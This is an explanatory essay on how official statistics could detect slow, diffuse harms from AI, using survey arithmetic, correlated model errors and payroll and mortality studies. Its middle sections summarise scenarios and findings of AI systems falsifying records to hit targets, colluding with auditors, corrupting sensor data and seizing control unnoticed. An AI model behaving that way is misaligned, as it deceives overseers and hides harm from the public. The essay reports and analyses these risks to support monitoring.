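# Independent Official Statistics and the Detection of Diffuse Harm from AI

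## Diffuse harm, official statistics and AI-mediated information

Official statistics are figures that a public body, called a statistical office, produces under published methods for general use, such as a country's unemployment rate, death rate or population. These figures let a society notice diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people or many years that it is visible only in aggregate. Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause such harm. AI systems are also taking over parts of the work of gathering and reporting the figures, so a society could come to depend on AI to know how AI is affecting it.

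Suppose a country has a labour force of 30 million, and the use of AI raises its unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point a year. After one year, 30,000 more people would be out of work than without it, and after five years, 150,000 more. Who would know this, and from what evidence?

Very few of the 30,000 would know whether AI had cost them a job. A graduate who hears nothing back from an employer cannot tell whether software now does the job, another applicant got it or the firm ran out of money. The employer knows only about its own vacancies. The company that sells the AI system can see how people use it, but not which jobs employers never advertised. The rise is a difference between two rates, and detecting it requires a survey that has asked a representative sample of the country the same questions, in the same way, since before the rise began.

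Even then, the signal is faint. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US unemployment rate, explains why in *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. A monthly change must reach about 0.21 percentage points before BLS treats it as statistically significant, meaning larger than chance variation in the sample would readily produce. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were that large. A harm that raises the rate by 0.1 points a year adds less than 0.01 points a month.

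Arithmetic like this underlies the claim that diffuse harm from AI can't be detected without independent official statistics, and the worry that AI could hide its own harms. The claim is disputable, because academic surveys, court cases and AI companies' own logs are also evidence, and even a perfect unemployment series would measure a rise in joblessness without identifying AI as the cause.

### Incidents and diffuse harm

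Much of the public record of harm from AI consists of incidents, which have a date and usually an identifiable victim. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Both collections define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Harms that build up without a single triggering event are therefore unlikely to appear in either. Li and colleagues give the loss of critical thinking as an example, since it takes months or years to measure.

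A wider definition of an incident does not solve the problem. The OECD's definition allows an incident to be an "event, circumstance or series of events" (quoted in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*). But the OECD's monitor collects news reports, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that news-based collections over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A teenager relying on a chatbot slightly more than last year is unlikely to make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, accordingly warns that it probably under-counts dependency and other harms that accumulate slowly.

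Rising counts are also hard to interpret, because they depend on people's willingness to report, the number of people using AI and the frequency of harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The two entries from 2024 that met their definition represented two cases of harm, while the twelve from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from entries that each represented many cases. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people. Three others described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about its users.

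Some laws also focus on single events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, uses the phrase "a single incident" and has no rule for adding small incidents together. EU rules, by contrast, require financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause.

A society also can't count on the people affected to report the harm. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives two reasons. AI systems are opaque, so people may not know that one has harmed them (the "knowledge gap problem"), and the harm to each person may be too small to justify a complaint (the "threshold problem"). In testimony to Canadian legislators, available on openparliament.ca, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone said it is very difficult to tell whether a biased hiring system kept a particular applicant from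 getting a job, but easier to see the bias across a group.

Smuha proposes a public monitoring body modelled on the European Environment Agency, though she concedes that air pollution is easier to measure than damage to the rule of law. Statistical offices face a similar difficulty, because they can add up harms to individuals but are much less useful when the harm is to an institution or a shared interest that no sum of individual losses captures.

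Four diffuse harms from AI are plausible enough to look for, though none has been established. Employers may offer fewer first jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. People may lose skills that they hand over to AI, and the same report cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Users' mental health may also worsen. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites an OpenAI figure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users show risk signs for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in a given week, but the figure does not show how many would have shown them without using ChatGPT. Finally, people may draw on a narrower range of sources if a few AI systems answer questions that once sent them to many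 places.

In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harm that AI-generated content might do to the information people receive. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all in one-off experiments. They argue that measuring impact outside the laboratory requires a baseline from before the change and a way to rule out other causes. Long-running official statistics can supply the baseline, but they seldom establish the cause.

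### How a figure is made

A statistical office differs from the rest of government in how it may use what people tell it. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a guide for American agencies, gives income as an example. A statistical agency uses a family's income to calculate the median or the poverty rate, while an agency that runs a food-aid programme uses it to decide whether to help that family. US law generally forbids statistical agencies from using people's information to make such decisions about them, which gives people less reason to distort their answers.

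An official figure is produced and read in five steps: event, record or answer, coding and estimation, publication, and reading. Statisticians usually divide the work more finely. *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), the standard description from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has eight phases, all carried out by the producer. The five steps also include the event and the reading, which the statistical office does not control.

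Whether official statistics show an event in a person's life, such as losing a job or falling ill, depends on how they define it. Under the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) definitions, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week is employed. Someone without a job who has not looked for one in the past four weeks is counted as outside the labour force rather than unemployed, unless they are awaiting recall from a layoff. If AI reduced the number of entry-level jobs, and graduates responded by taking a few hours of bar work or giving up the search, the unemployment rate might not change. BLS also estimates the number of "discouraged workers" who have stopped looking, but that estimate helps detect the harm only if someone thinks to check it.

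Next, someone must record the event or report it when asked, which can happen in three main ways. A census tries to count everyone. A sample survey questions some people and uses their answers to estimate figures for the rest. The sound way to choose those people is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Administrative records are data that an organisation keeps as part of its work, such as payrolls, police files or death registers.

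The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* (2014) explains why the United States uses a sample survey to measure unemployment. Unemployment insurance records leave out people whose benefits have run out, who do not qualify or who never apply. A monthly census would cost too much, take too long and tire the public. Instead, interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. Each household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four. About three-quarters of the sample therefore stays the same from one month to the next, which makes changes easier to measure. Interviewers ask what people did last week and what they have done to find work, but never whether they are unemployed.

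The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates* defines two types of error in a survey of this kind. Sampling error arises because a different draw of households would have given a slightly different result, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling error covers everything else, including refusals, wrong answers and processing mistakes, and a larger sample does not correct it.

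Administrative records avoid sampling error but depend on people's habits. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) quotes an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that, according to a Gallup survey, as many as 14 million Americans may have cancelled a visit to a health provider within the past month because of information from an AI tool. If 100,000 people have an illness and 80% of them see a doctor, there will be 80,000 records. If 102,000 people have it a year later but only 77% see a doctor, there will be about 78,500. The number of records falls even though the number of people with the illness has risen by 2%. This is drifting bias, a measurement error that changes over time and so can hide a real trend or create a false one. A constant error does less damage because it does not change the direction of the trend.

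Coding and estimation turn the raw data into a number. Coding sorts answers into categories. A computer applies the definitions to class each person as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force, while other software or clerks match each job description to a standard occupation. The US Census Bureau now uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for part of this work. Gerard reports that software coded about 30% of cases in 2012 and clerks coded the rest, and that the language models have cut the number of cases that go to clerks by about 500,000 a year. One way to test such a system is to have people measure a small random sample without AI, called a reference sample, and compare it with the larger set of AI-processed data.

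Statistical agencies use imputation to replace missing data with estimated values, and weighting to match the sample to the population in age, sex, race and place. These adjustments can be as large as the harm to be detected. The share of American adults working or looking for work fell by 0.62 percentage points between March 2025 and March 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.4 points of that to new population estimates in the weights. The remaining 0.22 points were below the 0.36 needed for statistical significance.

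Publication determines what the public sees and when. A figure has its effect at the last step, when people read it, and few readers can check it. They get it from a table, a headline, a minister's speech or, increasingly, a chatbot's reply. An AI-mediated channel is a route for information in which an AI system records, answers, sorts, estimates or summarises what people then rely on. One example is a chatbot that tells a voter the unemployment rate. Another, much less visible to readers, is the Census Bureau's use of AI to code jobs.

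### Two meanings of "independent"

People who call for independent statistics may mean either of two things. One is professional independence, a statistical office's power to decide methods, content and release dates without outside direction. Where an office has this power, nobody with an interest in a figure can alter it. The National Academies say an outsider can breach this independence by dictating how to measure something, moving a release from before an election to after it, or the reverse, suppressing a finding, or rewriting the press release to favour one view.

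Independent errors, by contrast, are a matter of how two sources relate. Their errors are independent if they do not tend to occur together, so that one source can expose the other's. Census-takers rely on this when they check a count with a second survey. In simplified form, if the census correctly counts C people, the survey finds P, and M of those P also appear in the census, then

estimated population = C × P / M.

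In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the census counts 900. The survey finds 800 people, of whom 720 are in the census. Since the census caught 90% of the people in the survey, it presumably caught 90% of everyone, which puts the population at 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. The comparison shows that the census missed 100 people, though the survey found only 80 of them. As the National Academies explain, this reasoning requires that being counted in the census not affect a person's chance of being counted in the survey.

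Now suppose the missing 100 people avoid officials of every kind. The survey finds 800 of the other 900, all 800 match, and the formula gives 900 × 800 / 800, or 900. The two sources agree perfectly, but both miss the same 100 people. The National Academies call this error "correlation bias". Their *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the Census Bureau checked the 2020 US census with a survey of this kind and with demographic analysis, which builds a population estimate largely from records such as births and deaths. The Bureau ran both checks itself, so they could catch its mistakes but would have been weak protection against an order to falsify the count.

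Language models could cause sources that used to err independently to share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Results from multiple-choice tests may not carry over to job titles or medical notes, but they are reason enough to test whether two AI-processed sources provide independent evidence.

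Professional independence and independence of errors can each exist without the other. Suppose a country's statistical office and a university run separate surveys of depression, with separate samples, and no minister can interfere with either. Both ask people to describe their symptoms in their own words, and both use the same language model to sort the replies. After an update, the model starts classifying a phrase that young people use for despair as "tiredness". Both series level off in the same year and seem to confirm each other. The surveys are still professionally independent, but their errors are correlated because they share a model.

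In the neighbouring country, human interviewers run a survey of depression and pharmacies keep records of antidepressant sales. The survey misses people who refuse to answer and the records miss people who take no medicine, but these errors are largely unrelated. Both sources show a rise. But the minister's staff control publication, and they release a lower figure and withhold the pharmacy data. An outside check, a measurement of the same thing by someone neither the statistical office nor its government controls, could expose the minister. In the first country, the university's survey was already an outside check, but it failed because it used the same model.

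## The argument that AI could hide its own harms

In both of these imaginary countries, depression spreads while the published figures suggest otherwise. Several researchers argue that AI could cause similar failures on a much larger scale. Put together, their arguments amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI causes serious diffuse harms, which people can detect only by counting.
2. AI systems take over much of the counting, from collecting answers to reporting results.
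3. The resulting figures look normal while the harm grows.
4. Nothing else reveals the harm while people can still correct it.

Conclusion: AI seriously harms a society that does not find out in time.

The argument doesn't require an AI system that wants to deceive anyone, but all four premises must be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%. People who make the argument usually claim only that this could happen, and a 24% chance of serious harm would be enough to cause concern.

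The evidence on first jobs, skills and mental health does not yet show whether AI causes serious diffuse harm. AI has begun to do some of the counting, as at the US Census Bureau, but governments can still decide which parts of the work to leave to people. It is harder to say whether the figures would look normal while a harm grew, and whether anyone would discover the harm by other means.

### From easy targets to machine-made sensors

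In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will make it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, and that these goals will displace what people really want. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier than helping people live well.

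Statistical offices publish figures like reported crime and reported life satisfaction. In Christiano's account, law enforcement eventually reduces complaints by hiding its failures and manipulating the public. At first people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later this becomes too complicated for them, and they hand the task to AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure. Looking prosperous is one of the AI systems' goals, and Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

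Human institutions already behave like this to some extent. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which influences officers' pay and promotion. In one year, New York's recorded crime was down by 80%, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. If so, for every 100 crimes at the start, there were still 60, of which only 20 were recorded. Clarke takes these figures from a podcast, so they are only a rough guide.

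In 2021 Christiano wrote a short story about a society that tries hard to keep its measurements reliable. AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People can no longer evaluate the systems' plans, so they judge the results, such as the money in their accounts. Some early failures are obvious. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports excellent quarterly results, but the revenue does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages from it so that all seems well.

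When people discover a fraud, they sensibly penalise the AI system responsible and train it on the corrected figures. They also audit the auditors, watch the auditors' offices on camera and check each camera against a hundred others. This works for a time, but the economy grows too complicated for people to follow, and machines start to build and maintain the sensors. Some AI auditors report that nothing is wrong. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot explain it in a way people understand. Eventually machines break into the sensors and seize the data centres, and no report shows that this has happened.

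Christiano's story is more pessimistic than his own expectations, and he did not offer it as a forecast. It assumes, for example, that no AI inspector could demonstrate the danger in terms that people would understand. But one of its lessons does not depend on the ending. If people fix only the failures they discover, the others remain. Suppose 100 AI systems are faulty, and audits can detect 50 of them. Once people have fixed those 50, the audits find nothing, although the other 50 are still running. The client in the story discovers the Ponzi scheme when trying to withdraw the money, but many diffuse harms have no comparable event that reveals them.

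### When the figures are accurate but incomplete

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a loss, which they call gradual disempowerment, that people could overlook even if every figure were accurate. As companies, governments and cultural institutions come to depend on AI instead of people, they have less reason to serve people's interests. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour, for instance, has little incentive to represent them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

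The economy could look healthy by traditional measures even as wages fall. If national income doubled from 100 to 200 while total wages fell from 60 to 30, labour's share of income would drop from 60% to 15%.

Each step towards such an outcome may be reasonable on its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a gradual accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents working together in simulated companies, found a similar pattern on a small scale. Each agent could approve a payment of up to $20 to a customer, but total payments were capped at $40 a quarter. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those the agents had permission to make the individual payments, so checking them one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong.

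To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring how much widely consumed cultural content comes from AI, and how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

Labour's share is the easiest of these to measure, because statistical offices already publish it. The others need new definitions. For example, statisticians would have to settle who made the decision when a manager approves an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds. A company could reduce its count of AI decisions by paying someone to click "approve". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where a subtle loss of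 control might go unnoticed until people have ceded their authority. It suggests that studies over time might detect the loss earlier, but says researchers first need a clear definition of disempowerment.

### Three routes to blindness

Figures could look normal while a harm grew. This could happen because AI systems learned to improve the indicator, because they made unintended errors, or because their owners decided what they should report. Each cause needs a different remedy.

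When an AI system is judged by an indicator, changing the indicator may be easier than changing the conditions it measures. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses 40 simulated jobs to test whether agents will break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. In one example, a script accepts patients only if a laboratory result is 10.0 or lower, and an agent decides that it needs to "correct" the patients' records. Anyone who later used the records could easily mistake the altered results for real ones. When models reviewed their own conduct afterwards, they often judged it unethical, so ignorance of the rules does not fully explain the violations.

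The researchers designed these jobs to put agents under pressure, and agents may behave better in other conditions. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents that tried only to maximise their profits showed no misconduct, and none sent a message to its rival. Where an indicator does create pressure, the remedy is to check it against a measure that has no influence on how anyone trains or rewards the AI system. For example, if a police force judges its AI system by recorded crime, that system should not also run the survey that asks people whether they have been victims.

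AI systems can also make the same errors without any pressure to cheat, as in the example of the two depression surveys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humanity's resilience has historically depended on having many parts that fail in different ways. The remedy for shared errors is to vary the method, for instance by using a reference sample.

An accidental error could as easily show a false harm as hide a real one, but people are more likely to investigate the false harm. If a coding error makes reported unemployment jump, journalists will ask about it and statisticians will look for the cause. An error that hides a real rise leaves the figures looking ordinary, so few people have a reason to investigate. Even if errors are random, those left uncorrected could therefore hide harm more often than they overstate it.

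Finally, an AI system may report exactly what its owner wants. A company could instruct its chatbot to describe the evidence of harm as inconclusive, or stop recording complaints that would reveal the harm. Governments can also influence what AI systems tell people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites reports and public tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests, in line with China's content rules. Refusing a question is different from falsifying a statistic, but both keep some of the truth from the public. Making AI systems follow instructions more reliably would not help, because the owner gives the instructions. A legal right to see the underlying records would help, as would an outside check by someone the owner does not control.

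A remedy that doesn't fit the problem could make people falsely confident. A second AI model from another company might reveal that the first model's owner had slanted it, but it would be much less useful if both models made the same mistakes.

### Would people correct the problem anyway?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 post by the pseudonymous writer grue_slinky, argues that people usually notice when a new tool gives them something they do not want. For example, the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a fast method for solving optimisation problems in the late 1940s, later used it to plan his own diet. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, and after he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. He eventually settled for a common-sense diet.

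Dantzig was well protected, however, because the recommendations were obviously absurd and could do no harm unless he followed them. An AI system that acts on its own can do harm without anyone following its advice, and a harm such as an extra tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate does not look absurd. YouTube's recommendation system is a closer comparison, since it was already in use when its faults appeared. It began by maximising clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from users' feedback. So people can correct a system after releasing it, at least when its owner sees the problem and wants to fix it.

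The same post points out that there was no particular evidence of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s. That proves little, because AI then played a minor part in the economy. But the argument has a weakness, because no evidence could count against it if reassuring figures count as a sign of concealment. People who take the argument seriously should say in advance what would change their minds. Years of close agreement between AI-processed figures and a reference sample would be a good reason to worry less.

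Commentators also disagree about how easily people could catch an AI system tampering with figures. Clarke argues that people who tamper tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, but that machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied in a comment on Clarke's post that such systems are much easier to interpret than human beings, so replacing one official with one AI system should make little difference. Shah added that replacing a whole institution might be worse, and Clarke agreed that this was the case he had in mind. Another commenter observed that one can ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. The exchange gives statistical offices a reason to keep people at several stages of the work who can explain what they did.

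Jedlička objects that theories of gradual decline towards catastrophe leave out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it. As examples of resistance, he points to the English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–1812 and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds. That would make harm easier to detect, because statisticians could compare places that adopted AI early with similar places that adopted it late.

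These points count more against the claim that the public would be passive than against the claim that a harm could stay hidden. The textile workers knew what was replacing them. Jedlička himself says that people respond to their interpretation of events, and that what the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than the actual cause. People could therefore mobilise against the wrong harm. He also concedes that some risks become visible only much later, or once they are deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change.

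*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asks whether people could simply respond to problems as they emerge, and suggests that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do. AI might also produce better statistics by finding patterns that human analysts miss. But people can respond only to problems they can see, and they would need evidence from outside the AI system to know that the system was well aligned.

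### What people can learn without statistics

People also discover harm through their own experience, and through courts, journalists and elections. People can judge something as familiar as the price of food from experience, as Argentines did when they distrusted their government's inflation figures, but experience is a poor guide to small changes in things people see less often.

In the earlier example, AI raises the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point a year in a country with a labour force of 30 million. If the rate began at 4%, someone who knew 200 people in the labour force would know roughly eight unemployed people. Five years later they would know nine, and would be unlikely to see a trend. But if all 150,000 of the extra unemployed were among a million recent graduates, they would make up 15% of that group, and students, parents and lecturers would soon be talking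 about it. People can therefore notice from experience a harm that is small across the country but concentrated in one group, though they may not be able to tell whether AI is the cause.

How easily a mental health harm can be detected depends largely on its severity. Someone who suffers a breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot is an identifiable victim, and doctors, journalists and courts can investigate what happened. A court may also order a company to hand over records that a survey would not obtain. But individual cases cannot show how common a harm is, and a slight rise in anxiety among millions of users would give few of them a reason to sue.

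Journalists depend on people who know something and are willing to talk. In New York, police officers told interviewers that crime had fallen by less than the records showed. If an AI system had altered the records by itself, there might have been no officer who knew about it and could tell them.

Voters can use elections to express dissatisfaction without knowing its cause, but they may not be dissatisfied. Clarke expects a period in which most people are better off than before. Defenders of the current course could then point to rising figures, while critics might have only a vague sense that something was wrong. Governments may also prefer to deal with visible crises. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) explores this tendency with a theoretical model and simulations.

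Lost skills are harder to notice. People who always have AI available may never discover what they can no longer do without it, although a teacher could find out by setting an exam that bans AI. A narrower range of sources is harder still to notice, because someone who asks a chatbot about a new law does not know which newspaper or government page they would otherwise have read. To detect the change, researchers would have to record what many people read and compare it with what people read before chatbots became common.

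## How a slow harm becomes visible in figures

To detect any slow harm, statisticians need a comparison of this kind, with a baseline measured before the change began and a definition that stays the same from then on. They also need enough precision to tell a real change from chance. To connect the change to a cause, they need a comparison group that the cause affected less.

A missing baseline is the hardest of these problems to repair. A statistical office can enlarge its sample next year, but it can't interview people in 2021. Anyone who starts a survey of writing skills in 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared, can measure only what changes from then on. It is also easy to change a definition and accidentally make new results hard to compare with old ones. If a survey stops asking whether people felt anxious in the past month and starts asking about the past week, fewer will answer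 yes, even if people feel no better. A careful office asks both versions for a while and measures the difference.

A comparison group shows what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose unemployment rises by 2 percentage points among young graduates and by 1.5 points among older graduates, whose jobs AI has affected less. A general slowdown could explain the 1.5 points common to both groups, leaving 0.5 points that AI might explain. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that unemployment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and critics usually challenge that assumption.

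### How long detection takes

Suppose a country surveys its people every year about depression. The sample includes 3,000 young adults, and about 10% of them report symptoms. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's result and the result of asking everyone in the same way. For one year's rate it is

√(0.10 × 0.90 × 1.5 / 3,000) ≈ 0.67 percentage points.

The 1.5 in this formula is the design effect. Interviewers save on travel by visiting several households in the same area, and neighbours tend to be alike, so a second household on the same street adds less information than one in another town. Weighting some answers more than others also loses information. A design effect of 1.5 means these 3,000 answers give only as much information as 2,000 from a simple random sample.

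An estimated change between two years includes the sampling errors of both. If the samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is 0.67 × √2, or about 0.95 points.

By the usual 5% standard, a measured change is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But a true change of that size would pass the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. To be detected 80% of the time, a true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. This survey's standard error is 0.95 points, so the smallest change it can reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.95, or about 2.7 points.

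If AI raised the rate by 0.3 points a year, the harm would take about nine years to show. By then the true rate would be 12.7%, and in a population of 3 million young adults, 81,000 more people would have symptoms than at the start. With 30,000 respondents instead of 3,000, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.84 points. The wait would fall only to about three years, because the error shrinks inversely with the square root of the sample size.

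Analysts can detect the harm a little sooner by using every year's figure instead of only the first and last. If the harm grows steadily, they could detect it after about seven years by fitting a straight line through all the results from the smaller survey. Adding a comparison group of 3,000 would lengthen the wait to more than twelve years, because subtracting that group's change also adds its error, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 3.8 points. The evidence that would best connect the harm to AI would therefore take the longest to gather, unless the comparison group was much larger. A government could act sooner on weaker evidence if it accepted more false alarms.

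### Drifting bias

All these sums allow only for chance and leave out bias. Leaving chance aside instead, each year's figure is the true rate plus that year's bias. Subtracting one year from another gives

observed change = true change + change in bias.

A bias therefore distorts the trend only if it changes over time. The table shows how a harm of 0.3 points a year would look under a constant bias of −2 points and under a bias that starts at zero and falls by 0.3 points a year.

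| Year | True rate | Observed, constant bias | Observed, drifting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 11.8% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 12.7% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

No sample size can reveal the harm in the last column. A larger sample would make matters worse by giving people more confidence in the wrong answer. With 30,000 respondents, the office could announce after nine years that the rate had not changed, with a margin of error of only 0.6 points, when it had risen by 2.7 points.

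The bias is unlikely to cancel the harm exactly, but partial cancellation also greatly delays detection. With a drift of −0.2 points a year, the observed rate would rise by only 0.1 points a year, and the survey of 3,000 would need about 27 years to detect the rise.

Bias can drift for many reasons, including falling response rates. AI use could cause both the harm and the drift, for example if relying on chatbots made people more depressed and also kept them away from doctors.

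A reference sample can expose some kinds of drift much sooner than the main survey can expose the harm. Suppose that each year people classify a random 3,000 of the answers that an AI system has classified, and disagree with the system on 2% of them. The standard error of the system's net error would be about 0.26 points, and a drift of 0.3 points a year would show in three to four years. The check is this sensitive because people and the system classify the same answers, so differences between respondents cancel out. But it covers only how answers are classified, so it can't reveal that the most depressed people have stopped answering.

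### A rise in deaths that went unnoticed

Sometimes a harm goes unnoticed even though the figures are accurate, precise and public. In November 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton published *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans in the 21st century*. They drew on death records that the US government had been collecting and releasing for years.

Between 1978 and 1998, the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 fell by about 2% a year, much as it did in other rich countries. After 1998 it continued to fall in those countries, but among white non-Hispanic Americans it rose by about 0.5% a year, from roughly 382 deaths per 100,000 in 1999 to 415 in 2013. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and chronic liver disease accounted for much of the increase, which was steepest among people with no education beyond high school. Case and Deaton estimated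 that if the earlier decline had continued, about 488,500 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2013.

A shortage of data does not explain the delay. About 110,000 people in this group died each year, and chance alone would make that total vary by roughly its square root, or about 330. By the same arithmetic as for the depression survey, a rise of 0.5% a year would be distinguishable from chance within three years, and the break from the earlier 2% decline would have been distinguishable after one year. Influenza and other causes make deaths vary more than this, but not enough to explain a delay of nearly 17 years.

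The rise was hard to see because the most familiar figures combined this group with others. Most deaths occur in old age, and the age-adjusted national death rate was falling. Death rates were also falling among Black and Hispanic Americans in midlife, which made the rise look smaller in any figure for the whole age group. Specialists had noticed parts of it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned of an epidemic of painkiller overdoses in 2011 and reported a rise in middle-aged suicide in 2013. But an expert on overdoses had no particular reason to add up deaths from every cause in one ethnic group and compare the total with France's or Sweden's.

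Even after the rise in the death rate was discovered, its size was open to dispute. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach pointed out that the large baby-boom generation was moving through the 45–54 age band, so people in the band were slightly older on average in 2013 than in 1999. Part of the rise came from this shift, because older people die at higher rates. In their age-adjusted figures, the death rate rose until about 2005 and then levelled off, which was still far worse than the continued fall in other countries.

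### Young workers in payroll records

Economists studying AI and jobs have tried to look at the right subgroup early. The best-known attempt, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month. Data for a second set of firms go back to 2018.

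The study sorts occupations into five equal groups, or quintiles, by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, using published ratings produced with GPT-4. It then compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in later months. The comparison groups are less exposed workers of the same age and older workers in the same occupations.

Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19%. For every 100 exposed young workers at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their numbers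 had grown as fast as those of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The study's headline figure was a relative decline of 13% when it first came out in August 2025, and 16% in a later version. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The August 2026 revision uses the simpler comparison, by which the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Comparing only the headline figures would suggest that the gap grew by six points in a year, but measured the same way throughout, it grew by four.

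The gap in employment between exposed and unexposed occupations comes from hiring. Separation rates, which cover both dismissals and resignations, fell in both groups, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. The distinction between these two uses relies on the AI company Anthropic's own data on how people use its chatbot, Claude.

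Several rival explanations fit less well. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or how easily it can be done from home. Education is harder to rule out. Before adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell 18 points relative to the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces that to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In the larger set of firms, whose data begin in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the relative fall from 19 points to 6, which chance could explain.

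It isn't clear which estimate is better. If something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates' job prospects, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the formal knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

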